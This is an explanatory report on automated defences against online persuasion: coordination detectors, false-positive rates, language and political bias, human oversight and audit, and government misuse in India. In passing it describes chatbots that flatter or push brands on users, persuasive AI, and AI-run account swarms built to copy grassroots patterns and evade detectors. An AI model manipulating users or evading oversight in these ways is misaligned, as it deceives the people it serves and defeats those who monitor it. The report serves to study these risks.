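# Human review, audit and transparency for automated defences against online persuasion

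## What are automated defences against online persuasion, and what does overseeing them mean?

An automated defence against online persuasion is a system that detects or counters attempts to influence people online, with little or no human decision-making in each case. Social media platforms run such systems on all their traffic, some governments run or commission their own, and individuals can install one in a browser. The main targets are influence operations, which are organised and usually concealed efforts to shift opinion or behaviour, often through accounts that hide who runs them.

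Machines now make most content moderation decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. The Board is an independent body of human rights experts that reviews how Meta enforces its rules on Facebook and Instagram. In April 2020, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, asked for automated moderation to be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. By July 2026, when York and McSherry published *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* on the group's site, it was no longer realistic to demand that it be temporary.

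Oversight has to guard against both unnoticed errors or bias against particular groups and deliberate misuse by whoever controls the system, for instance to silence critics. A check that catches errors may not catch misuse. A reviewer inside the company may well spot a wrongly suspended account, but offers no protection against misuse if they take orders from the person responsible for it.

### The kinds of defence

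A coordination detector flags accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent, regardless of what they post. The operator still has to decide what to do about them. The most severe options are removing posts and suspending accounts. A milder option is demotion, where the post stays up but the platform shows it to fewer people, and its author may never find out.

Labels and corrections add information but leave the post up. The Oversight Board reviewed an edited video that looped a moment of footage to make President Biden seem to touch his granddaughter inappropriately. It concluded that a label can sometimes prevent viewers from being misled, and that labelling restricts free expression less than removal does.

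Counterspeech is a reply meant to rebut or defuse a harmful message, as an alternative to removing it. An AI system that publishes or sends counterspeech on its own is a defensive agent, which is awkward because the defence is itself a form of persuasion.

Other defences are tools that users run themselves. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that monitors a person's chat with an AI assistant and raises an alert when the assistant flatters the user, pushes a brand or shows one of three other manipulative patterns.

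### Content, behaviour and conversation

These systems differ in what they examine, and much of the argument about overseeing them turns on this.

Content-based systems assess what a post says or shows, but they handle context poorly. In one of the Oversight Board's early cases, an Instagram nudity classifier removed a picture about breast cancer symptoms, even though the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese. Meta then improved how its software reads text inside images. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send to human reviewers 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed. Judging content for persuasion also means deciding what is false or misleading, which many people do not want a platform or a government to do.

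A system that judges behaviour avoids some of this by working from who posted what, when, and alongside whom. Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" in 2018 for groups of pages or people who work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing, and in 2019 it made fake accounts central to the definition. But *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 papers, points out that protests, boycotts and the Arab Spring also depended on online coordination. The survey also describes how Facebook added "coordinated social harm" in 2021, which covers networks of mostly authentic users who organise to break its rules and cause harm. Because this category doesn't depend on accounts being fake, somebody has to judge what counts as harm.

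Another kind of defence monitors conversations. AI Watchdog, for example, classifies a chatbot's replies turn by turn. It monitors the same person it is meant to protect, which means reading a private exchange. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose an openly available model partly so that the analysis could eventually run on the user's own machine.

### From signal to appeal: a detector in election week

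Suppose a platform runs a coordination detector in the week of a national election and lets it suspend accounts. Such detectors exist, and *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) describes one in enough detail to follow its early stages.

The detector records the posts each account reshared, the hashtags it used and the links it posted. It ignores accounts with too little activity to judge, and it does not consider what the posts mean.

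The method scores how similar two accounts are, giving more weight to rarer items because two accounts posting the same obscure link is better evidence of a connection than both using a popular hashtag. If *n* of the *N* accounts in the data used an item, its weight is ln(1 + *N*/*n*). Among 10,000 accounts, a link that 10 of them posted gets a weight of about 6.9, and a hashtag that 5,000 of them used gets about 1.1. The method lists how many times each account used each item and multiplies each count by the item's weight. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 0 if they have no items in common and 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions.

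Two very busy accounts will overlap a good deal by chance, so high similarity alone is not suspicious. The method simulates 100,000 pairs of accounts that are just as active but pick items at random, with popular items picked more often. If β of the *B* simulated similarities are at least as high as the real one, the pair's p-value is (1 + β)/(1 + *B*). A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce similarity this high.

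The correction can change which accounts are flagged. In data from a Cuban operation, Silva and colleagues compared two pairs of accounts with nearly the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. A rule that flagged every pair above 0.7 would have flagged both. But the p-value was below 0.01 for the less active pair and above 0.9 for the busier pair, whose overlap was, if anything, lower than expected by chance.

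The detector does the same for reshared posts, hashtags and links. In the variant that performed best on average, it multiplies the p-values for each pair of accounts, then multiplies those products across all of an account's partners. It then ranks accounts from most to least suspicious.

Someone then has to set a threshold on the ranking. A low threshold catches more of the operation but also wrongly flags more legitimate posts or accounts, which are called false positives. A high one improves precision, the share of flagged items that were rightly flagged, but misses more of the operation. The right threshold can't be determined by mathematics alone. Silva and colleagues warn that their combined scores are not calibrated p-values, because the signals overlap and the method doesn't correct for testing so many pairs. A threshold of 0.05 therefore does not mean that 5% of innocent accounts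 get flagged. The system's operator has to find the error rate by checking real cases, and it will vary between operations. The same variant of the method ranked accounts almost perfectly on a Venezuelan operation and did worse than chance on an Iranian one.

The system either suspends every account past the threshold or sends some of them to a person first. Delay does more harm in election week, because influence operations and genuine campaign volunteers both do their work before polling day.

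**Notice** means that the platform tells the user what it did and why. The Oversight Board wants the platform to also tell the user whether a human or a machine made the decision. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to send a user a statement of reasons when they restrict that user's content or account.

In an **appeal**, the user contests the decision and supplies context that the detector could not have had. For example, forty accounts may have posted the same links because they belong to the same local party branch. Even a successful appeal can come too late if it takes eight days and the election is held in the meantime.

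Oversight can attach at any of these stages, and a person, a log and an outside auditor can each do something different there.

| Stage | A person can | A log can keep | An outside auditor can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | choose which behaviour counts | the posts and links behind each match | test whether the chosen signals fall harder on some groups |
| Score | inspect the highest-ranked accounts | each score and the software version behind it | rerun the scoring on the same data |
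| Threshold | set the cut-off and sign for it | every change, with its date and author | measure precision on a random sample |
| Action | approve, stop or reverse a suspension | what happened, when, and on whose authority | compare how the system treated similar accounts |
| Notice | write a reason the user can answer | the text the user received | check the stated reason against the real one |
| Appeal | decide afresh, with the user's context | the outcome and the time it took | look for patterns in the reversals |

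Public debate tends to focus on the action stage, and on having a human approve each suspension. That reviewer sees one account at a time. If a manager lowers the cut-off two days before the vote, or adds an opposition hashtag to the signals, each case may still look reasonable to the reviewer. The log of threshold changes would show what happened, if someone outside the chain of command can read it.

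### In, on and over the loop

A human is *in the loop* when they approve each decision before it takes effect. In the election example, this would be an analyst who confirms every suspension. A human is *on the loop* when they watch the system and can step in, which would be an analyst who watches a dashboard and can halt the detector. A human is *over the loop* when they set the rules and review overall results, which would be a policy team that sets the cut-off and later studies the totals.

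Sources use these terms differently. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list "human-in-command" as the third form. *Principles into Practice*, which deals with military AI, notes that a person over the loop may have less ability to intervene than one on the loop, or less information to act on. *Human Agency and Oversight* defines in-the-loop as the *capability* for human intervention in every decision. This is much weaker than requiring approval, because a reviewer who could stop any suspension but never does would satisfy it. Even real approval can become a formality through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

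How much oversight a system needs depends on the stakes. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), recommends more formal and fail-safe oversight for systems likely to put people's rights at high risk. It accepts lighter arrangements for other systems, but wants oversight clearly defined and properly documented in every case. Suspending political speakers in election week almost certainly belongs near the top of that scale.

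Three more terms concern checking after the fact. An audit trail is a stored record that lets someone later reconstruct and check a decision. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use a more demanding notion, "decision–action lineage", which traces the chain from the source data through the inference and the decision to the action and its effects. An independent audit is an examination against stated criteria by someone outside the operator. Transparency means that the operator tells affected users, researchers or the public how the system works and what it has done. Transparency does not replace an audit, because a platform can publish many figures without letting anyone verify them.

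### How much persuasion is there to defend against?

The strongest recent evidence that AI persuades well is a preprint first posted in June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It reports four experiments in which 6,923 people discussed UK policy questions or a charity donation in text chats with either an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who were offered cash prizes and had weeks of notice. AI moved attitudes 4.6 percentage points further than these debaters did. Relative to a control group, it also raised more than three times as much real money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

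The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of what it writes. When limited to human message lengths and typing speeds, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

But the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the team went back to participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The participants were also paid volunteers, and the conversations were long, with a median of 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues say that such conditions are hard to reproduce outside a survey, and that exposure may matter more than skill for mass persuasion.

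The best-known influence operation fell short on exposure. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked the Twitter feeds of 1,496 Americans to surveys taken before and after the 2016 presidential election. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the Russian accounts, and exposure was heaviest among strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed held about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

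*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) summarises this as no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. That is slightly stronger than the original finding, because Eady and colleagues counted abstention as one of several ways a voter might move away from a candidate and did not test turnout separately. Their study is also observational, covers a single platform and cannot rule out indirect harm, such as a loss of faith in the election once the operation became public.

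The two sets of findings are compatible because Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effects of long conversations, while Eady and colleagues measured the effects of posts seen in a feed. Nobody has yet shown an operation that combines the persuasive power of long conversations with the reach of a mass campaign, but the case for automated defences rests partly on the expectation that someone will run one.

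### The argument for watching behaviour

Schroeder and colleagues think AI removes the limits that staff costs, human working speed and slow trial and error placed on the Russian operation. They describe "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, coordinate towards a goal while varying their wording, and adapt to responses with little human supervision. Their greatest fear is that swarms will create a false impression of consensus, since people are influenced by what others around them seem to believe.

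Their main remedy is always-on detection, which is software that scans live traffic for statistically unlikely coordination. They aim it at inauthentic behaviour rather than false claims, so that no platform or regulator has to decide what is true. It is meant to make operations more expensive to run and more likely to be exposed, though they do not expect it to stop every attack.

They do not trust platforms to do this voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising money. They do not fully trust governments either, since officials could use a badly drafted mandate to punish platforms selectively. So they want detectors to be legally mandated and publicly audited, and companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated inauthentic activity, with a process for dealing with false positives. They would enforce the rules financially,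 for example by shutting non-compliant platforms out of advertising markets and app stores. They also propose optional "AI shields" that let users label or hide posts from likely swarms, and they would allow defensive agents only under strict democratic control.

The proposal is right that a rule about behaviour is easier to apply even-handedly than a rule about truth, but someone still has to judge which coordination is inauthentic. Schroeder and colleagues concede that it is difficult to tell a swarm from a genuine burst of grassroots activity. The swarms they describe also vary their wording and timing, which makes them the accounts a similarity score is most likely to miss, while volunteers who openly repost the same links every morning are easy to find.

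In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale, and they expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first. In such teams, local people would lend the accounts their knowledge and credibility, while software would produce posts in volume. This would probably make the operations even harder to tell apart from ordinary political campaigns.

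## How often do these systems hit the wrong people, and who are they?

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags if the accounts it targets are rare. Suppose 100,000 of a platform's 10 million accounts, or 1%, belong to an influence operation, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 90,000 accounts correctly and 99,000 wrongly, so its precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation, would be about 48%.

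If the operation is a tenth of that size, the detector catches 9,000 accounts and wrongly flags 99,900. Precision falls to about 8%, even though the detector is just as good at telling the two kinds of account apart. The number of innocent people it flags hardly changes, because that depends on how many innocent people there are.

In general, if π is the share of accounts that belong to the operation (the prevalence), *r* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of innocent accounts that it flags, then

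precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

At 0.1% prevalence, the platform would have to cut its false-positive rate, *f*, from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 to reach 90% precision while still catching 90% of the operation.

Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. In the first example, the detector classifies 98.9% of accounts correctly, slightly fewer than the 99% it would get right if it never flagged anyone.

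How much a higher threshold helps depends on how rare the operation is. The first row of this table repeats the example above, and the catch rates and false-positive rates in the other rows are invented.

| Threshold | Operation's accounts caught | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision at 1% prevalence | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 1% | 48% | 8% |
| Strict | 60% | 0.1% | 86% | 38% |
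| Very strict | 30% | 0.01% | 97% | 75% |

With the very strict threshold and the small operation, the platform misses seven in ten of the operation's accounts, and a quarter of those it flags are innocent. Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what the platform does with the accounts it flags. A precision of 8% might be tolerable if analysts review them, though they would see eleven innocent accounts for every guilty one, but it would be far too low for automatic suspension. The platform doesn't know the prevalence in advance, and prevalence changes from month to month, so the only way to learn the precision is to check a random sample of flagged accounts.

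### Why grassroots campaigns look coordinated

In practice, false positives affect particular kinds of people, rather than a random 1% of users as in the example. Coordination detectors wrongly flag people who act together for ordinary reasons.

Most of these detectors link accounts that do the same thing at about the same time, then search the resulting network for unusually dense clusters. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes one network of 68 accounts that made synchronized posts with identical content. Of these accounts, 21 had auto-generated usernames ("user" followed by a long number). Another group promoted the same web page, used no hashtags and posted within five minutes of each other. These signs are fairly convincing together but weak individually, since party volunteers who share a link on request will also post within minutes of each other.

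*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as three separate properties. Activists can be coordinated and authentic, while a person running one fake account is inauthentic without being coordinated. Researchers have become good at detecting coordination but have had limited success in telling whether it is authentic or harmful. A platform that suspends accounts for being coordinated is therefore using coordination as a proxy for inauthenticity or harm.

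Part of the problem is deciding how much simultaneous activity independent people would produce anyway. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, studied this with data on 26 known operations mixed with ordinary accounts. For each pair of accounts that acted on the same item, such as a link or a hashtag, they measured the average gap between one account's action and the other's next one. Like Silva and colleagues, they compared each pair with simulated chance, but they randomised the timing of the actions and tried four versions of "chance":

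- Spread all actions evenly over the whole period of the data.
- Spread each account's actions evenly over the time when that account was active.
- Keep each account's daily routine, so that two people who both post at lunchtime don't look coordinated for that reason.
- Keep each item's popularity curve, so that two people who both react to a viral post in its first hour don't look coordinated either.

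They then calculated the share of cases in which a fast statistical test should be able to detect the operation, counting each pairing of one operation with one type of action, such as reposting, as a case. The share was 84% and 81% for the first two versions, 54% once the method allowed for daily routines, and 36% once it allowed for virality. Some of that last drop occurs because the data include only a sample of ordinary accounts. Many links therefore have just two recorded sharers, and the fourth version cannot detect anything unusual in those. But much of what looks like coordination under the cruder versions is people keeping regular hours or responding to the same news.

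The cruder versions nevertheless recovered the known operations best. They also made ordinary accounts look the most synchronised, so the setting that catches the most of an operation also casts the most suspicion on everyone else. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that the benchmark overstates how well these versions work, since the known operations may have been caught by platforms because they did not hide their timing.

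Small operations are also harder to detect. Each pair of accounts gets a score of −ln(*p*) − 1, where *p* is the pair's p-value, and independent pairs average zero. To detect a group of *k* accounts hidden among *n*, a standard test needs the pairs in the group to average more than √*n*/(*k* − 1). In a population of 10,000, a group of 101 needs an average score of 1, and a group of 11 needs 10. For the group of 101, no test is reliable below an average of about 0.3, even with unlimited computing power. These limits are approximate because they assume a very large population and independent pairs. The real operations averaged between 0.37 and 3.43, depending on which model of chance was used.

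A detector still returns a group when the operation is too faint to find. Iannucci and colleagues found unusually dense clusters in almost every case they examined, although many studies treat such clusters as evidence of coordination. Under their second model of chance, ten cases fell below the theoretical limit for detection. Their main method returned a significantly dense group in all ten, but none of those groups matched the real operation better than a random selection would.

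When all seven types of action were pooled, the median precision was between 4% and 22%, depending on the version. The groups the method returned consisted mostly of ordinary accounts, which looked 1.5 to 3.8 times as synchronised as the actual operation. A stricter threshold would not fix this, because the ordinary accounts score higher than the operation's accounts.

The same mistake has misled researchers. Earlier studies suggested that influence operations run by different states coordinated with one another. Pantè and colleagues (2025), cited by Iannucci and colleagues, added ordinary accounts for comparison and found no statistical evidence of such coordination.

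The overlap between swarms and genuine activists may well grow. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to copy the statistical patterns of genuine grassroots mobilisation, and any given detection threshold will catch more genuine activists as the copies improve. They also expect people to discredit real users by falsely accusing them of being bots, and a platform's mistaken flag would lend weight to those accusations.

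### Bot detectors and AI-text detectors

Other detectors look at one account or one piece of writing at a time, and the best-known tests of them are several years old. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, examined Botometer, a tool many academics used to count bots on Twitter. They found that it mistook many humans for bots and many bots for humans, and was less reliable outside English.

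In January 2023 OpenAI released a detector for AI-written text that, by the company's own figures, caught 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. At those rates, if one text in ten were AI-written, 76% of the texts it flagged would be human-written. OpenAI withdrew the tool six months later.

In *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on essays from an English proficiency exam. On average, the detectors labelled about 61% of these human-written essays as AI-generated, but they made very few errors on essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors and writing models have both changed a great deal since then, so these figures are not a reliable guide to current error rates. However, the unequal treatment of non-native writers resembles what happens in content moderation.

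### Language and dialect

The figure critics quote most often is 77%, from internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked in 2021. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), it shows how often the company's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) instead attributes the figure to human moderators, who flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content.

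The two accounts differ on whether software or people made the errors. Neither account makes clear what the 77% is a share of. It is probably the share of some set of flagged or removed posts that turned out to be harmless, because if it were a share of all harmless Arabic posts, Facebook would have deleted most of what its Arabic-speaking users wrote. Under the likely reading, precision would be 23%, which is very bad, but when the posts a detector is looking for are rare, its precision can be that low even if it flags only a small fraction of harmless posts.

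The documents are more informative about causes. According to one, over-reliance on AI filters in the Middle East led to "a lot of false positives and a media backlash". Most of the moderators were Moroccan, had trouble with the 30 or so other dialects of Arabic, and sometimes relied on Google Translate.

Facebook apologised for removing content and, according to Arab News, said its algorithms had confused the al-Aqsa mosque, the third-holiest site in Islam, with the Al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a militant group. A later review suggests that the error began with a person. BSR, a consultancy that Meta commissioned to examine its conduct during the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza, reported in 2022 that an outsourced worker had put the hashtag #AlAqsa on a block list after taking terms from a US Treasury list.

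BSR also found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. BSR found bias that affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, but no intent to discriminate. Making the Arabic classifier more accurate would not remove this kind of bias, because it comes from running a classifier on only one side of a conflict.

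Platforms with weak language skills tend to enforce their rules both too much and too little, as the Oversight Board points out, and the same people can suffer from both. In an example of too little enforcement from the leaked documents, Facebook's engineers struggled to detect when the many Filipinos working as domestic staff in the Middle East reported abuse by their employers, because the company could not flag words in Tagalog.

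Errors often start with the training data. EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, which found inconsistent, biased and inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. Companies had hired few annotators who spoke these languages, and the languages had changed. English has a similar problem with dialect. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that models trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if their authors were African American.

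Large language models (LLMs) handle more languages than older classifiers do, but unevenly. Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* (2025), a summary of a discussion among the organisation's members, attributes this to training data that is mostly English. The gap widens when a crisis breaks out somewhere with little data, because new slang and events appear faster than anyone can collect examples. In one case from the discussion, faulty automatic translation turned harmless Arabic phrases into violent commands. The summary also rates AI tools as fairly good at judging what is visible in a post, such as nudity, but much worse at judging misinformation, which requires knowledge of the outside world. This weakness matters for defences against persuasion, which mostly judge content that requires such knowledge.

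LLMs took over about half of Meta's human moderation requests in 2025, and the company plans to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays the Financial Times. Meta claims that its models make 13% fewer errors than humans and catch 10% more violations. Staff say the models still remove or hide harmless posts, and that the tools struggle most outside English, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), which relays the Guardian.

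Both accounts could be true. Suppose that a tenth of decisions concern poorly served languages and that human reviewers make errors at the same rate in every language. If the switch to LLMs cuts errors by 20% in the well-served languages and raises them by 50% in the others, total errors still fall by 13%. An overall error rate therefore can't settle the dispute, and Meta's claim, as reported, includes no breakdown by language.

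One outside count weakly supports the staff's view. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The count includes only cases the group learned of, so part of the rise may reflect better reporting, and it does not show how many takedowns were mistakes.

### Political leaning in machines and people

Replacing a classifier with an LLM also raises the question of which political views influence its decisions. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) tested how giving a model a political identity in the prompt affects its classifications. They had six open models answer a political questionnaire in the role of each of 200,000 briefly described fictional people. The questionnaire places people on two axes, economic left to right and authoritarian to libertarian. For each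 model, they kept 400 personas from the extremes and had the model classify the same posts and memes for hate speech in each role.

For five of the six models, average accuracy with personas was within 1.3 percentage points of accuracy without them, but personas changed how readily the models flagged content. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, flagged 31.5% of text posts when it played authoritarian right-wing personas and 36.7% when it played libertarian left-wing ones, although the accuracy of the two groups differed by only one percentage point. The study's figures suggest that, in every 10,000 posts, the left-wing personas would catch about 200 more hateful posts and wrongly flag about 300 more harmless ones.

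A second test used only posts that counted as hateful and attacked political groups, such as communists or conservatives. The personas tended to catch attacks on their own side and play down attacks on the other. They also agreed more with personas from the same part of the political spectrum, especially in larger models.

Civelli and colleagues' results show that a platform could, by accident or deliberately, shift the burden from one political group to another by adding one line to a prompt, with almost no change in its accuracy figures. The experiment does not show that any model moderates with a political slant by default. The researchers chose extreme personas on purpose, and they cite work showing that a model's apparent politics can change with small changes in the wording of a question.

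Human moderators can also be biased, so they are not a neutral standard for comparison. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) review earlier research which found that moderation fell disproportionately on political conservatives, transgender users and Black users, and that vague rules and heavy workloads made moderators less even-handed. In their own experiment, 50 people judged real disputes between customers and businesses from Dianping, a Chinese review platform. Those who worked alone showed five biases in favour of the more powerful party. Among those who also received suggestions labelled as AI-generated, most of these biases were weaker, but one was stronger and a new one appeared.

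Li and colleagues wrote the suggestions beforehand from the judgments of real moderators, without using an AI. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to good advice they believe comes from an AI, and a real model might give worse advice. The disputes were also commercial, and the results may well differ for political ones.

Human bias can also carry over into the models that replace human reviewers. Meta trains its moderation models on reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder. If those reviewers were harder on one dialect or political group, a model that faithfully reproduces their decisions will be too, and a test that scores the model against the reviewers' decisions will count its biased decisions as correct.

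### Do unequal sanctions prove bias?

Many complaints about political bias are based on a difference in outcomes, such as a platform suspending more conservatives than liberals. Bias can produce such a difference, but so can a neutral rule when one group breaks it more often.

Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 90% of rule-breakers and wrongly flags 1% of other accounts. It would flag 1,880 accounts in a group of 10,000 where 20% break a rule, and 545 in a group of the same size where 5% do. An innocent user has the same 1% risk of being flagged in either group, but the first group faces more than three times as many sanctions.

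Now suppose that only 5% of the first group break the rule, the same share as in the second, but that the detector wrongly flags 15% of the first group's innocent members. It flags 1,875 accounts, almost the same total as before, but 1,425 of them belong to innocent people, up from 80. Someone who sees only the totals cannot tell the fair detector from the grossly unfair one.

Mosleh and colleagues made this argument with real data in *Nature* in 2024. MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024) reports that they sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the US election in October 2020, half with a pro-Trump hashtag and half with a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the pro-Trump group and 4.5% of the pro-Biden group. But the pro-Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news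 sites. Seven other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023, showed a similar association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news.

An obvious objection is that the people who decided which sites are low-quality may lean left, in which case their ratings are biased too and the study uses one bias to excuse another. Reason, a libertarian magazine, expected its readers to think this, and Flam, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, reports that a New York Post story accused the researchers of inventing "fake science" to justify censorship.

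The researchers anticipated the objection and used two sets of ratings of 60 news sites, one from eight professional fact-checkers and the other from groups of ordinary people balanced between the parties. Both sets showed the fourfold difference. According to Flam, the researchers also collected ratings from an all-Republican group.

Two other studies suggest that such ratings measure more than political taste. *Social media sharing of low-quality news sources by political elites* checked its results against a second, independently compiled list of untrustworthy sites. By that list, the share of Republican politicians' links that went to untrustworthy sites rose from 5.9% in 2016–18 to 11.3% in 2020–22, while the Democrats' share stayed below 1%. *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* found that, after controlling for users' own ideology, those who followed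 politicians and other prominent figures with a record of false statements shared lower-quality news.

The reply deals well with the charge that liberal raters produced the result, but it leaves some gaps. The researchers chose the 60 sites, drawing equal numbers from mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news outlets. A rating of a site is also a crude measure of a post, since an unreliable site can publish a true story. The study compared suspensions with what people had shared, so it could not show that Twitter suspended them *for* sharing it. The researchers accept that they have not ruled out bias by the platform, and claim only that unequal suspensions are not evidence of it.

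*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) avoids the first two of these problems by studying Community Notes, the programme in which users of X write corrections to posts and rate each other's notes. X shows a note only if it gets a high enough score from a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. The judgment is therefore about a particular post, and no fact-checker or researcher makes it.

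Users proposed 218,382 notes in English on posts by identifiable Republicans or Democrats between January 2023 and June 2024, and 60% were on posts by Republicans. Republicans' posts received 70% of the 19,569 notes that passed the algorithm, 2.3 times as many as Democrats' posts. Their share was highest for posts about health, at 82%, and lowest for posts about the economy, at 64%.

Renault and colleagues considered two other explanations. The first was that Republicans might post more on X, but in a random sample of 474,394 English posts, Democrats posted more, so the difference per post is, if anything, larger than 2.3. The second was that Democrats might dominate among the people who write and rate notes. The imbalance should then be largest among proposed notes, where anyone can target an opponent, and shrink once a note needs support from both sides, but it grew.

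This is strong evidence against the idea that biased judges explain the whole difference, but it has weak points. The researchers inferred each user's party, mainly from the accounts the user followed, and the ratio drops from 2.3 to 1.7 if they use only one of their methods. Also, the algorithm rates the notes, not the posts, so if the notes on Republican posts were better written or sourced, more of them would pass even if the posts were no more misleading.

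A platform that acts against unreliable news will sanction more conservatives, at least in the United States in these years, even if it applies its rule with perfect neutrality. A platform that acts against some other behaviour may sanction more of another group. Whoever chooses which behaviour to target is therefore partly deciding who will be sanctioned, and no test of the detector's fairness covers that choice.

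To show that enforcement itself is unfair, critics need error rates for each group, meaning how often platforms sanction people who broke no rule. Successful appeals reveal some of these errors, but only among people who appealed. By this measure, the case about Arabic is stronger than the case about American conservatives. The 77% figure is a poor statistic, but both it and the BSR review concern posts that Meta should have left alone, whereas Twitter's suspension totals don't show how many of the suspended users had broken no rule.

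## How can a defence be turned into a tool of control?

Most of the errors described so far were unintended. But anyone who can decide what a defence treats as manipulation can also use it against their critics. Governments can do this by law or by private pressure, and owners can do it by changing a setting. People with no authority over the system can sometimes do it with false reports.

### India's fact-check unit

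In April 2023, India's government amended its Information Technology Rules so that a fact-check unit it chose could identify posts about the central government's business as "fake, false or misleading". Platforms then had to make reasonable efforts not to host those posts. A platform that refused risked losing its safe harbour, the legal protection from liability for what users post.

The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and an association of magazines challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court. In January 2024 the two judges disagreed. According to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*, Justice Patel considered "misleading" entirely subjective and feared that platforms would remove posts of uncertain legality to keep their protection. Justice Gokhale thought the challenge premature because it rested largely on fears of misuse.

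A third judge, A. S. Chandurkar, broke the tie against the government that September. According to Bar and Bench's *Five reasons why Bombay High Court struck down IT Rules Amendment*, he objected that the unit would be "the arbiter in its own cause" and did not accept that a later court challenge was an adequate safeguard. He also found that the rule left its key terms undefined and, without good reason, applied to online information but not to the same information in print. The court formally struck the rule down on 26 September, as Rediff's *'Unconstitutional': HC formally strikes down govt's fact checking unit* (2024) records.

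The unit never used its new power because the Supreme Court suspended its appointment in March 2024. Opponents could challenge the power before it was used because the government had set it out in a published rule. Misuse is not always visible, which makes Justice Gokhale's preference for waiting until it happened less convincing.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal but refused to suspend the High Court's judgment in the meantime. When asked who decides what is fake, the government answered "when we see it, we know it is fake", according to The Wire, citing The Hindu.

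### One order, thousands of copies

By then, India had a more powerful tool. Since 2023, federal and state agencies, including the police, have been able to send platforms takedown notices for content barred under any law. A government website called Sahyog has carried these notices since 2024. According to *What is Modi's automated takedown law* (2026), changes in February 2026 cut the time platforms have to comply from 36 hours to three and required the largest platforms to use technical measures, such as automated tools, to find and remove "exactly identical" content.

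A single order can remove many posts when a platform automatically detects copies. Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. It attributes the rise to automated detection of "100% identical copies", not to more legal requests.

Software usually finds copies by reducing each image or video to a short code, called a hash, and comparing the codes. With the strictest kind of hash, changing one pixel produces a different code, so a trivial edit prevents a match. Looser kinds still match after cropping or compression, but they produce more false matches. Even a perfect match doesn't show why someone posted the item. Participants in the Global Network Initiative discussion noted that hash-matching tools routinely take down lawful speech, including documentation of abuses, because the tools cannot distinguish harmful content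 from reporting about it.

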